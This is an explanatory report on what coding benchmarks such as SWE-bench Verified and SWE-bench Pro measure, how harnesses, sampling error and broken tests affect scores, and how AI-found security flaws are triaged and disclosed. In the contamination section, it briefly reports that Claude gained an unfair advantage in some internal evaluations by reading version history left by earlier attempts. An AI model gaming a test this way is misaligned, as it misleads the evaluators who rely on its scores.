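# What coding benchmark scores measure, and the evidence that AI models find security vulnerabilities on their own

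## How coding agents are tested and how software flaws are reported

A coding agent is an AI language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Researchers and AI companies test these agents mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded programming tasks. They also have agents search real software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to do harm. The best agents now solve about 95% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of software repair. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities with a single model. Both figures are based on older routines that programmers use to fix bugs and security researchers use to report flaws.

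### From a bug report to a merged fix

Most tasks in software-repair benchmarks began as ordinary bugs in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose to change. For example, a user of a calendar library, a package of code that other programs reuse, might find that its function for adding months to a date crashes the program when adding one month to 31 January. The user would typically open an *issue*, a public report on the project's page, saying "Adding a month to 31 January crashes. I expected 28 February." Users also open issues to ask for new features.

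A volunteer reads the issue, finds the faulty lines and writes a *patch*, a proposed change to the code. To offer it to the project, the volunteer opens a *pull request*. GitHub, the website where much open-source work takes place, defines this in *About pull requests* as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch of a project into another. The volunteer also adds a test, a few lines of code that run the function and compare its result with the right answer. Automated checks run on the proposal, and other contributors comment on it line by line. A *maintainer*, who decides which changes enter the project, then merges the patch, asks for more work or declines it. Maintainers sometimes decline patches that work, for instance because the code is hard to read.

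An agent can take the volunteer's place. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits. The harness passes the issue to the model, carries out the commands the model writes, returns their output and ends the run when the time or money runs out. In the calendar project, an agent would typically search for the function, reproduce the crash, edit a few lines and run the existing tests before submitting its patch.

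A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of repair tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with the best one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. It scored 95% after researchers corrected faults in the grading and switched to a less restrictive harness. The main SWE-bench Verified leaderboard lists systems of very different designs, and the SWE-bench team runs a separate "Bash Only" comparison for comparing the models themselves.

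### How hidden tests grade a patch

The history of a fixed bug contains nearly everything needed for a benchmark task: a description of the problem, the code before the fix, a correct solution and a test. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from such histories. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each human-written fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The human fix in each task is the *reference patch*, often called the gold patch.

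If the calendar bug were such a task, the agent would receive the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Epoch AI, a research group, describes this as what a maintainer of the project would see. The agent would not see the *hidden tests*, the automatic checks that grade its patch. These come in two sets:

- *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the old code and must pass after the patch. Here, 31 January 2025 plus one month must give 28 February 2025.
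- *Pass-to-pass tests* already pass on the old code and must go on passing. Here, 15 January plus one month must still give 15 February.

The second set checks whether a repair has broken something else. A patch that returned 28 February for every date in January would fix the crash and pass the first test, but it would fail the second. A task counts as unsolved if any test in either set fails. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 tests per task that check existing functions. Often fewer tests check that the bug itself is fixed, since only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests and the other 60% have just one.

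This method can fail a reasonable solution, because the tests come from one particular human solution and the agent cannot read them. The issue therefore has to specify everything the tests check. If the user had left out the words "I expected 28 February", an agent might sensibly have fixed the crash by returning 1 March and failed the tests. The method also counts a patch as a success if the tests pass, even if no maintainer would merge it.

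A benchmark's main score is the *resolved rate*, the share of its tasks on which the patch passes all the hidden tests. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%, or about 45 of the 2,294 tasks. The number of attempts also affects the score, because a model's output varies from run to run. If an agent succeeds at a task in 75% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while its chance of succeeding all three times is 0.75³, or about 42%. Either figure could appear in a report as the agent's success rate.

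*Contamination* is a model's exposure, before or during a test, to the tasks or their answers. SWE-bench consists of public code, which AI companies use in large amounts to train their models, so a model may have been trained on the reference patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to students who get the questions and answers before an exam, who may not remember every answer but will do better than students who never saw them. Exposure can also happen during a test. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier attempts had left in the project folder.

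A benchmark reaches *saturation* when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, agents scoring 95% and 96% differ by five tasks, a gap that luck in a single run could produce. Anthropic adds that near the top, a large gain in ability can look like a small gain in score because only the hardest tasks remain.

### From discovery to a public CVE number

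People report security flaws differently from ordinary bugs because a public issue would also alert attackers. Suppose many photo apps use the same open-source library to open image files. The library mishandles certain damaged files, and an attacker could send one to make an app leak private data. This flaw would meet the definition of a vulnerability in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The calendar crash would count only if an attacker could exploit it, for example to knock a public service offline.

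A security researcher might discover the flaw by reading the library's code or by *fuzzing*, which is automatic testing with random inputs. A fuzzing program feeds the library huge numbers of odd files and records which ones make it malfunction. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) notes that OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service that Google runs for open-source projects, had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by May 2025. Automated tools were thus finding thousands of flaws before language models were used for this work. The flaw is a *zero-day* if the makers of the image library do not know of it when the researcher finds it.

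The next step is *triage*, checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. Many reports fail this check. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that some reports are too vague to reproduce, while others describe flaws that the software's makers already know about or are fixing. A report of a flaw that does not exist is a *false positive*. The *true-positive rate* of a search is the share of checked reports that are real vulnerabilities. (Statisticians call this share precision, and use "true-positive rate" for something else.) If reviewers check 100 reports and confirm 90, the rate is 90%. The rate does not cover unchecked reports or flaws that the search missed.

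Reviewers also judge how serious the flaw is, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In the current version, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A flaw in a program that hardly anyone uses can be rated critical. A high score may also reflect a lack of information, because NIST's policy is to assume the worst and assign 10.0 when a maker announces a vulnerability without any details. An *exploit*, a working demonstration that an attacker could use the vulnerability, is stronger evidence of danger than a rating alone.

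The researcher now tells the library's maintainers in private. Security specialists call this process coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and the period of secrecy an embargo. Anthropic describes the industry's convention as publication 90 days after discovery or, if a patch is ready before then, about 45 days after the patch becomes available. The delay gives maintainers time to write a fix and users time to install it. It also prevents outsiders from examining the newest findings, so for months they may have only the finder's totals.

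The maintainers write and test a patch, release it and publish an advisory that describes the flaw. The advisory usually carries a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. For example, CVE-2026-5194 is a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that an Anthropic model found and the developers have since fixed. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that organizations with authority to assign numbers, often the software's own makers, can reserve one in advance and later publish or reject it. According to the CVE Program (2020), a published record needs only the number, a prose description and one public reference.

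The rules for assigning CVE numbers affect any count of vulnerabilities. All the photo apps in the example share the faulty code, so they share one CVE number. Two flaws that programmers could fix independently would normally get two. Under the rules, a flaw gets a number whether or not a fix exists, and a maker who doubts the flaw can have the record marked as disputed. A count of CVE numbers therefore shows how many separately fixable flaws someone accepted on reasonable evidence, but not how many of them are dangerous. A patch doesn't protect users until the app makers adopt the repaired library and users install the update, which is why CERT/CC treats deployment as a separate phase.

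### Four kinds of security achievement

News that an AI model "can hack" or "finds vulnerabilities" may refer to any of four achievements, which differ in what the agent knows at the start and what it has to produce.

| Achievement | What the agent starts with | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw | A description of the flaw and the unpatched code | An input that makes the flaw show itself |
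| Finding an unknown flaw | The code, without a description of the flaw | A report or demonstration that survives checking |
| Building an exploit | A known flaw, often with an input that triggers it | A working attack |
| Writing a fix | A known flaw and the code | A patch that removes the flaw and breaks nothing else |

Some benchmarks test one of these almost in isolation. *CyberGym* (2025) mainly tests whether agents can reproduce known flaws, using 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can build exploits. In each of its 898 cases, the agent receives a known flaw and an input that triggers it.

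An agent's success at one kind of security task is a poor guide to its success at another. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave agents separate detection, exploitation and patching tasks on the same 40 vulnerabilities, for which companies had paid rewards. With up to three attempts per task, OpenAI's Codex agent with the o3 model succeeded at 5 of the 40 detection tasks (12.5%), 19 of the exploitation tasks (47.5%) and 36 of the patching tasks (90%). Those models are long out of date, but Shi and colleagues found the same order in 2026 with newer agents and 920 vulnerabilities. The agents patched flaws well but still had difficulty discovering and demonstrating them. This is probably partly because the projects are so large that describing the flaw to an agent spares it most of the search. The median project in Shi and colleagues' collection has 613,227 lines of code, and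 the median reference patch changes seven lines.

The labels are not a reliable guide either. The exploitation task in *BountyBench* supplies the details of a known flaw, and Zhang and colleagues compare it to a company's work to reproduce a report it has received, so it lies somewhere between the first and third rows of the table. Reproduction and discovery can also overlap in practice. Some agents in the *CyberGym* tests were told to reproduce one flaw and accidentally triggered a different one.

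"Unknown" also has two meanings. In a benchmark, a flaw is unknown to the agent, but the examiners have an answer key and can grade thousands of attempts automatically. When an agent searches current software for zero-days, there is no answer key, so people have to check whether each report is right. Researchers call it *autonomous discovery* when an agent finds a vulnerability with no human help between the first instruction and its report, though the triage that follows may take a great deal of human work.

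A resolved rate and a count of vulnerabilities both depend on the choice of code and harness, and on the test or reviewer that decided what counted as a success. Anthropic cautions that automated evaluations can create false confidence when they do not match real use. A count of security reports can mislead in the same way if the reports were poorly checked or the flaws were trivial. It is therefore unclear how much a count of successes shows about what an agent can do outside the test.

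## SWE-bench Verified: what its 500 tasks ask and how scores reached 95%

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software-repair tasks in Python. OpenAI published it in August 2024 with the researchers who created the original SWE-bench, and AI companies soon adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability. Scores rose from 33% in OpenAI's first tests to 95% in less than two years. The tasks are real, but most are small bug fixes in a handful of well-known projects.

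### From 90,000 pull requests to 500 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues took the original 2,294 tasks from popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and more thoroughly tested. They filtered about 90,000 pull requests down to that number, in part by removing any task whose software would not install or run. The average issue is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, so a large part of the work is finding where to edit.

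Because these filters were automatic, they could check that the human fix passed the tests, but not whether someone who had read only the issue could write a fix that passed. OpenAI found that some tasks were nearly impossible because the hidden tests required details that were not in the issue.

OpenAI therefore asked 93 software developers with experience in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. Three developers then separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much necessary information the issue left out, and again on how far the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale.

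The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and many tasks had both faults. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. It then kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take more than an hour and picked the rest at random to reach 500. OpenAI concedes that its strict procedure probably removed some sound tasks.

With the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified, so the change of tasks alone doubled its score. Part of the gain came from easier tasks. The developers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take over an hour, compared with 9% of those in Verified. But the share of tasks solved also rose among tasks with the same estimated repair time, which suggests that the review had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

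### One task from issue to grade

OpenAI gives a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a sound task. SymPy's `kernS` function turns text into a formula. In the issue, a user reports that the function crashes on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The user includes the code that causes the crash, the line where it happens and Python's error message that the variable `kern` was "referenced before assignment".

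The agent starts with this issue and a copy of SymPy from before the fix. A sensible first step is to run the user's example to reproduce the crash. Python produces this error when a function reads a variable that has no value yet. The failing line checks whether the text in `kern` occurs in the input, so some path through the function must reach that line before `kern` has a value. The agent has to find that path and fix it, for instance by making the function skip the check when `kern` has no value.

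Once the agent submits its patch, the grading program applies it to the old code and runs the hidden tests. The new fail-to-pass check is a single line:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

The check passes if the function returns the right formula, so a patch that suppressed the error and returned nothing would fail. The patch must also pass the pass-to-pass tests. The grading program never compares the agent's patch with the reference patch, so the agent may solve the problem differently.

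The reviewers gave this task the best rating, 0, on both scales. The issue contains the exact input that fails, the test uses the same input, and only one answer makes mathematical sense.

Hidden tests can also catch a plausible but wrong patch. Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, in which a setting controlled how one section of a page looked. The model edited the correct function but wrote the change as if the setting were always on, so the patch failed a test that ran with the setting off.

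### What the 500 tasks contain

Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies 231 of the 500 tasks, according to counts in the programmer Simon Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). SymPy is next with 75, followed by Sphinx with 44, the charting library Matplotlib with 34 and the machine-learning library scikit-learn with 32. These five projects account for 83% of the benchmark, while the web toolkit Flask supplies a single task. A model that was good at Django but poor at everything else could therefore score over 40%.

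*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), published by Epoch AI, groups the tasks by the reviewers' estimates of how long each repair would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. The reviewers expected 39% of the tasks to take less than 15 minutes, 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour, and about 8% to take one to four hours. They expected only three tasks to take longer. Human fixes were larger in the groups with longer estimates, averaging 5 changed lines in the quickest group, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour group.

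The time estimates may be too low. METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix six of the tasks. Four of these were estimated to take under 15 minutes, but the engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain consider six tasks too few for strong conclusions. They also could not tell how well the engineers knew the code, and people new to a project usually need longer.

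Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, requests for new features make up 9%, and refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does, make up 4%. Some fixes are tiny. In one Django task, the software accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The reference patch, which OpenAI reprints, corrects this by replacing the same symbol in two lines.

How the tasks were selected explains much of this narrowness. A pull request that resolves an issue and also changes the tests is more likely to concern a small, isolated bug than a large redesign. Human reviewers then removed tasks with vague descriptions, which a fixed set of tests can't grade fairly. Brand and Denain conclude that Verified favors clearly written issues with unambiguous solutions, whereas engineers often work from vague requests. Some issues even suggest a fix. Brand and Denain see this as a normal feature of good bug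 reports, since many projects ask users for suggestions, though other researchers have called it a "solution leak".

SWE-bench Verified therefore leaves out large parts of software work. All its tasks are in Python, and all the issues date from 2023 or earlier. Raykar notes in *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?* that it has no complete web applications, even though nearly half the tasks come from a toolkit for building them. The tests also don't measure the work that Raykar lists as coming before and after the code itself: agreeing with the people who want the software on what it should do, designing how its parts will connect, and making the result secure and easy to maintain. The benchmark includes no closed company code, which models are unlikely to have seen in training.

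Agents' scores also seem to depend on how the request is worded. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* describes how Microsoft researchers rewrote SWE-bench issues as the short, informal messages that programmers type to a coding assistant. They found that public benchmarks could overestimate the agents' abilities by more than 50%. An agent that can fix a carefully described bug may therefore do much worse when the same bug is described briefly and informally.

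### From 1.96% to 97%

In the 2023 paper, a search program picked files from the project, and the model had to write a patch from those files without running any code, so it was not working as an agent. Claude 2 had the best score under these conditions, 1.96%, and reached only 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues supplied exactly the files that the human fix had changed. The table gives selected results from then on.

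| Date | Model or agent | Resolved rate | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Original SWE-bench |
| March 2024 | SWE-agent | 12.47% | Original SWE-bench |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | Verified |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Verified |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Verified |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | Verified |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Verified |
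| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | Verified |

The gains in the early rows came from better models, better harnesses and, in August 2024, a fairer set of tasks. The SWE-bench team's news list includes the score for SWE-agent, a harness that lets a model work as an agent.

Progress then seemed to stall. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached that score on 24 November 2025, according to the SWE-bench Verified page of the directory There's An AI For That. Two months after OpenAI's report, Claude Mythos Preview scored 13 points higher. Anthropic gave this model only to some security specialists and operators of important software. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, wrote on Hacker News that Verified was "now saturated at 93.9%".

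The two June scores, which R&D World took from Anthropic's documentation, are for the same underlying model. Anthropic released it to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards that pass some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It also released the model to selected partners as Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, published the September result. Its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard shows seven models from five companies at 95% or higher, all with the same simple harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 has 96.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has 96.2%. Vals AI also breaks the scores down by estimated repair time, which shows where the recent gains came from:

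| Estimated repair time | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 88% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 75% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 40% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 100% |

In Vals AI's tests, Opus 5 solved 103 more tasks than Opus 4.5, and more than half of these were tasks that take 15 minutes to an hour. Leaving aside the three longest tasks, the largest improvement in percentage terms was on tasks that take one to four hours. Newer models are evidently much better at the harder repairs in this set, although memorised answers may account for some of the gain.

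Developers now disagree about whether to publish the score. OpenAI stopped in February 2026 because of faulty tests and memorised answers, and asked other companies to stop too. But Alibaba reported 80.4% for Qwen 3.7 Max in May. Anthropic also continued, with sections on SWE-bench Verified in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which appeared in July. Vals AI has archived its leaderboard and no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

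### How the harness changes a score

On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI replaced its harness and computing environments, raised the limits on how much text a model could process, and tested the main models again. It reports on its SWE-bench Verified page that their performance improved significantly. The models had not changed, so the improvement came from the test conditions.

The new harness is still simple. The model can run commands, edit files with a text editor and apply patches, one action at a time. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history so the model cannot look up the human fix. The instructions also warn the model not to change the tests. A patch that renamed a function and updated the visible tests to match might be good programming, but it would fail the hidden tests, which use the old name.

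The gu-log blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% and GPT-5.2 scored 74% in Epoch AI's re-run. OpenAI had reported 76.3% for GPT-5.1, and gu-log attributes the gap of about eight points to the harness. Vals AI used a different simple harness and measured 69.8% for GPT-5.1 and 75.8% for GPT-5.2, both within two points of Epoch AI's figures.

Other comparisons show gaps of similar size or larger. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Brand and Denain measured 33% for one version of DeepSeek R1, whose developer had reported 57.6% with another harness. They found that some models often failed to use the tools in Epoch AI's earlier harness correctly, and each such failure made the model fail the task.

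A model can score lower with its own company's coding product than with a simple harness. Vals AI measured 82.6% for GPT-5.5 with the simple harness and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex took less than two minutes per task instead of about seven, and cost about half as much. It may score lower partly because its design saves users time and money.

The number of tasks varies too. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500, because 16 do not run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. A model that solved all of Epoch AI's 484 tasks but failed the other 16 would score 100% on Epoch AI's set and 96.8% on the full set. Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller, since models in other tests have solved at least 11 of the 16. But the leading models are now only one or two points apart, so leaving out even a few tasks can change their order.

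For these reasons, Epoch AI recommends comparing models on a common harness, and using the leading products to find out how much agents can do. Even a common harness changes over time, and the SWE-bench team warns that results from the first and second versions of its simple harness may not be comparable.

### Sampling error and half-point leads

Chance would affect the scores even if everyone used the same harness. Suppose the 500 tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. Another sample of 500 would contain slightly easier or harder tasks, and the same model would get a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a resolved rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is

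√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a score of 95% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/500), or 0.0097, which is about one percentage point. Statisticians usually report a range of two standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 93% to 97%. The top seven models in Vals AI's list all scored within that range. The standard error is largest at a score of 50%, where it would be 2.2 points.

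Smaller benchmarks have wider uncertainty ranges. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of repair tasks in many programming languages, reports a range for each score. On 60 tasks in the Go language, the best of the listed models solved 17.2% (range 8.7% to 25.8%) and GPT-5.2 solved 11.1% (range 4.8% to 17.5%). The ranges overlap so much that another 60 tasks could easily change the ranking.

A half-point lead on Verified amounts to two or three tasks. If two models near 95% had each been tested on a separate sample of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.4 points, nearly three times that lead. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ by half a point even though they are the same underlying model. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes such small gaps to Fable 5's safeguards, which sometimes route a task to Opus 4.8, rather than to a difference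 in ability.

Anthropic's scores are averages over five trials, according to Digital Applied. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in a single run, but not in the choice of tasks, because every trial uses the same 500. The formula also understates the uncertainty about how a model would perform on other software. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, Django, and a model that handles one Django bug well will probably handle similar ones well.

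When two models attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task is more precise than comparing their totals. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails help show which is better. If model A alone solves *a* tasks and model B alone solves *b*, A's lead is *a* − *b* tasks, with a standard error of roughly √(*a* + *b*). This error shrinks as the models' results match on more tasks.

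Suppose model A solves 475 tasks and model B solves 480, so that B leads by one point. The same totals could arise in different ways:

| Tasks only A solves | Tasks only B solves | B's lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 point | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 15 | 1 point | 1.0 points |
| 19 | 24 | 1 point | 1.3 points |

The last row is roughly what we would expect if the two models' failures were independent. Good models tend to fail on the same difficult or faulty tasks, which reduces the error. But even the first row is weak evidence that one model is better. If A and B were equally good and equally likely to win each of the five tasks, the chance that one of them would win all five would be 1 in 16, or about 6%. With three tasks, a lead of 0.6 points, it would be 1 in 4.

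The totals alone do not show which row applies. In one of the 2023 tests, Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama 13b, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained themselves, solved 91. Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama solved. This means Claude 2 solved about 72 tasks that SWE-Llama did not, and SWE-Llama solved about 53 that Claude 2 did not. Claude 2's lead of 19 tasks had a standard error of about 11, which is too large to rule out chance by the usual standard. A fair comparison of two models with nearly equal scores therefore requires the results for each task.

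## Two audits that found broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The formulas for sampling error assume that the hidden tests grade every patch correctly. OpenAI checked this in 2026 and found many *broken tasks*, whose descriptions or tests are so faulty that passing or failing shows little about a model's ability. In February it published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. In July it published an audit of Pro and withdrew the recommendation. Other researchers have studied tests so weak that wrong patches pass.

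### The February audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and audited the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked each fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%. OpenAI describes these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person.

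| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of unstated requirements | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault | 40.6% | 56 |

A test is overly strict if it rejects patches that do everything the issue asks. OpenAI's example comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Its pyreverse tool draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and wanted the diagram to show `a : String` for a variable `a` marked as text.

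The person who fixed this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. An agent could make pyreverse draw exactly the diagrams the user wanted and still fail because it gave its function a different name or didn't need one. Python would stop with an import error before running any tests in that file.

A task has unstated requirements when its tests check for behavior that isn't mentioned in the issue. OpenAI's example is SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function, which finds the whole numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The bug described in the issue is that the function misses *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, the result of `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, since 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17.

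The task description contains only this issue, but the pull request behind it fixed three. One of its changes made the function work when *p* is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three fixes. OpenAI saw models add the missing answer correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

OpenAI already knew about such faults in 2024. In one task from the original SWE-bench, the tests required a warning with the exact wording that contributors had agreed on in the pull request discussion, which the agent could not see. That year's review evidently left many faulty tasks in Verified. Overly strict tests are hard to notice by reading, because the reviewer has to think of correct solutions that the original programmer did not write.

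### What share of Verified is faulty

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI sampled tasks that o3 kept failing, and a task that rejects correct patches is much more likely than a sound one to be among them. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 41%, but the best models score more than twice that. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a review of 33 studies, consider the sample informative about how grading goes wrong but also warn against generalizing from it, since an estimate for the full benchmark would need a representative sample.

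The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. This is probably a minimum, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks. Few of those can be impossible, since o3 solved them consistently, but some may have tests that are too weak, which would have helped o3 pass.

Brand and Denain had estimated a lower error rate, 5% to 10%, in June 2025. They took the five best submissions on the public leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none of them had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14, or 35%, to be invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved raised it to 10%.

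OpenAI's figure is stronger in one way, because it counts tasks that teams of engineers had examined, while the earlier range is largely extrapolated from 40 tasks. But sample size alone doesn't explain the difference. We would expect more impossible tasks among those that five agents all failed than among those that o3 solved some of the time, but Brand and Denain found fewer faults in their sample, even though they say they judged strictly. For example, they counted one task as invalid because its issue mentioned negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. Either the two groups of reviewers had different ideas of a serious fault, or OpenAI's larger teams found faults that Brand and Denain missed.

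Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench Verified page, and adds that SWE-bench's developers have fixed many issues over time. The number of faulty tasks may therefore depend on which version a company uses.

### How SWE-bench Pro tried to avoid these faults

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, set out to build a benchmark with longer tasks, more varied software and clearer instructions. They took 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and divided them into three sets:

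| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, for later checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private startup projects | Private, with published scores |

The open-source projects' licenses all require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the projects. Most published scores are for the public set.

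A typical task in Pro is much larger than one in Verified, where 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines. Deng and colleagues excluded very small changes, and the average reference patch in Pro changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. The tasks include new features as well as bug fixes, and the projects use Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. Each project contributes at most about 100 tasks, so no project dominates Pro the way Django dominates Verified.

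OpenAI had removed unclear issues from Verified, whereas Scale AI hired people to rewrite them for Pro. Each task in Pro has a description of the problem and a list of requirements. If the tests rely on particular function names, the task also has an *interface*, which lists those names. In one task, the agent has to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements include writing a function named `stage_from_google_books` and skipping a book when Google Books returns more than one match. An interface would have prevented the fault in the pylint task.

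Scale AI also had people check whether each new test was relevant to the task and not too broad. It ran the tests several times on the reference patch and dropped tasks whose results varied.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect of the added text by giving two models only the problem descriptions. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions. This is plausible, although a detailed list of requirements also leaves the agent less to decide about what to build. Either way, about two-thirds of the models' successes depended on text that Scale AI had added. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may still reject valid solutions.

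### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

When Scale AI introduced SWE-bench Pro, the best models scored about 23% on its public set, compared with over 70% on Verified. OpenAI later reported that the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the test conditions also changed.

| Model | Score on the public set | Harness and limits |
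|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | SWE-agent, 50 turns and $2 per task |
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | SWE-agent, 50 turns and $2 per task |
| GPT-5, high effort | 41.8% | SWE-agent, 250 turns and no cost limit |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | mini-SWE-agent, run by Scale AI |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | mini-SWE-agent, run by Scale AI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | Anthropic's own harness |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.0% | Anthropic's own configuration |

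Deng and colleagues reported the early scores, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists the later ones, from Scale AI's own tests. GPT-5 at high effort scored 16 points higher under the looser limits. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7%.

Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* identifies the 80.3% as Claude Fable 5's score on Anthropic's own harness. At the time, the best score in Scale AI's tests was 59.1%. OpenAI therefore compares a medium-effort run under tight limits with a newer model run under its maker's preferred conditions. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* lists the 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, an average of five trials that Anthropic reported in November 2026.

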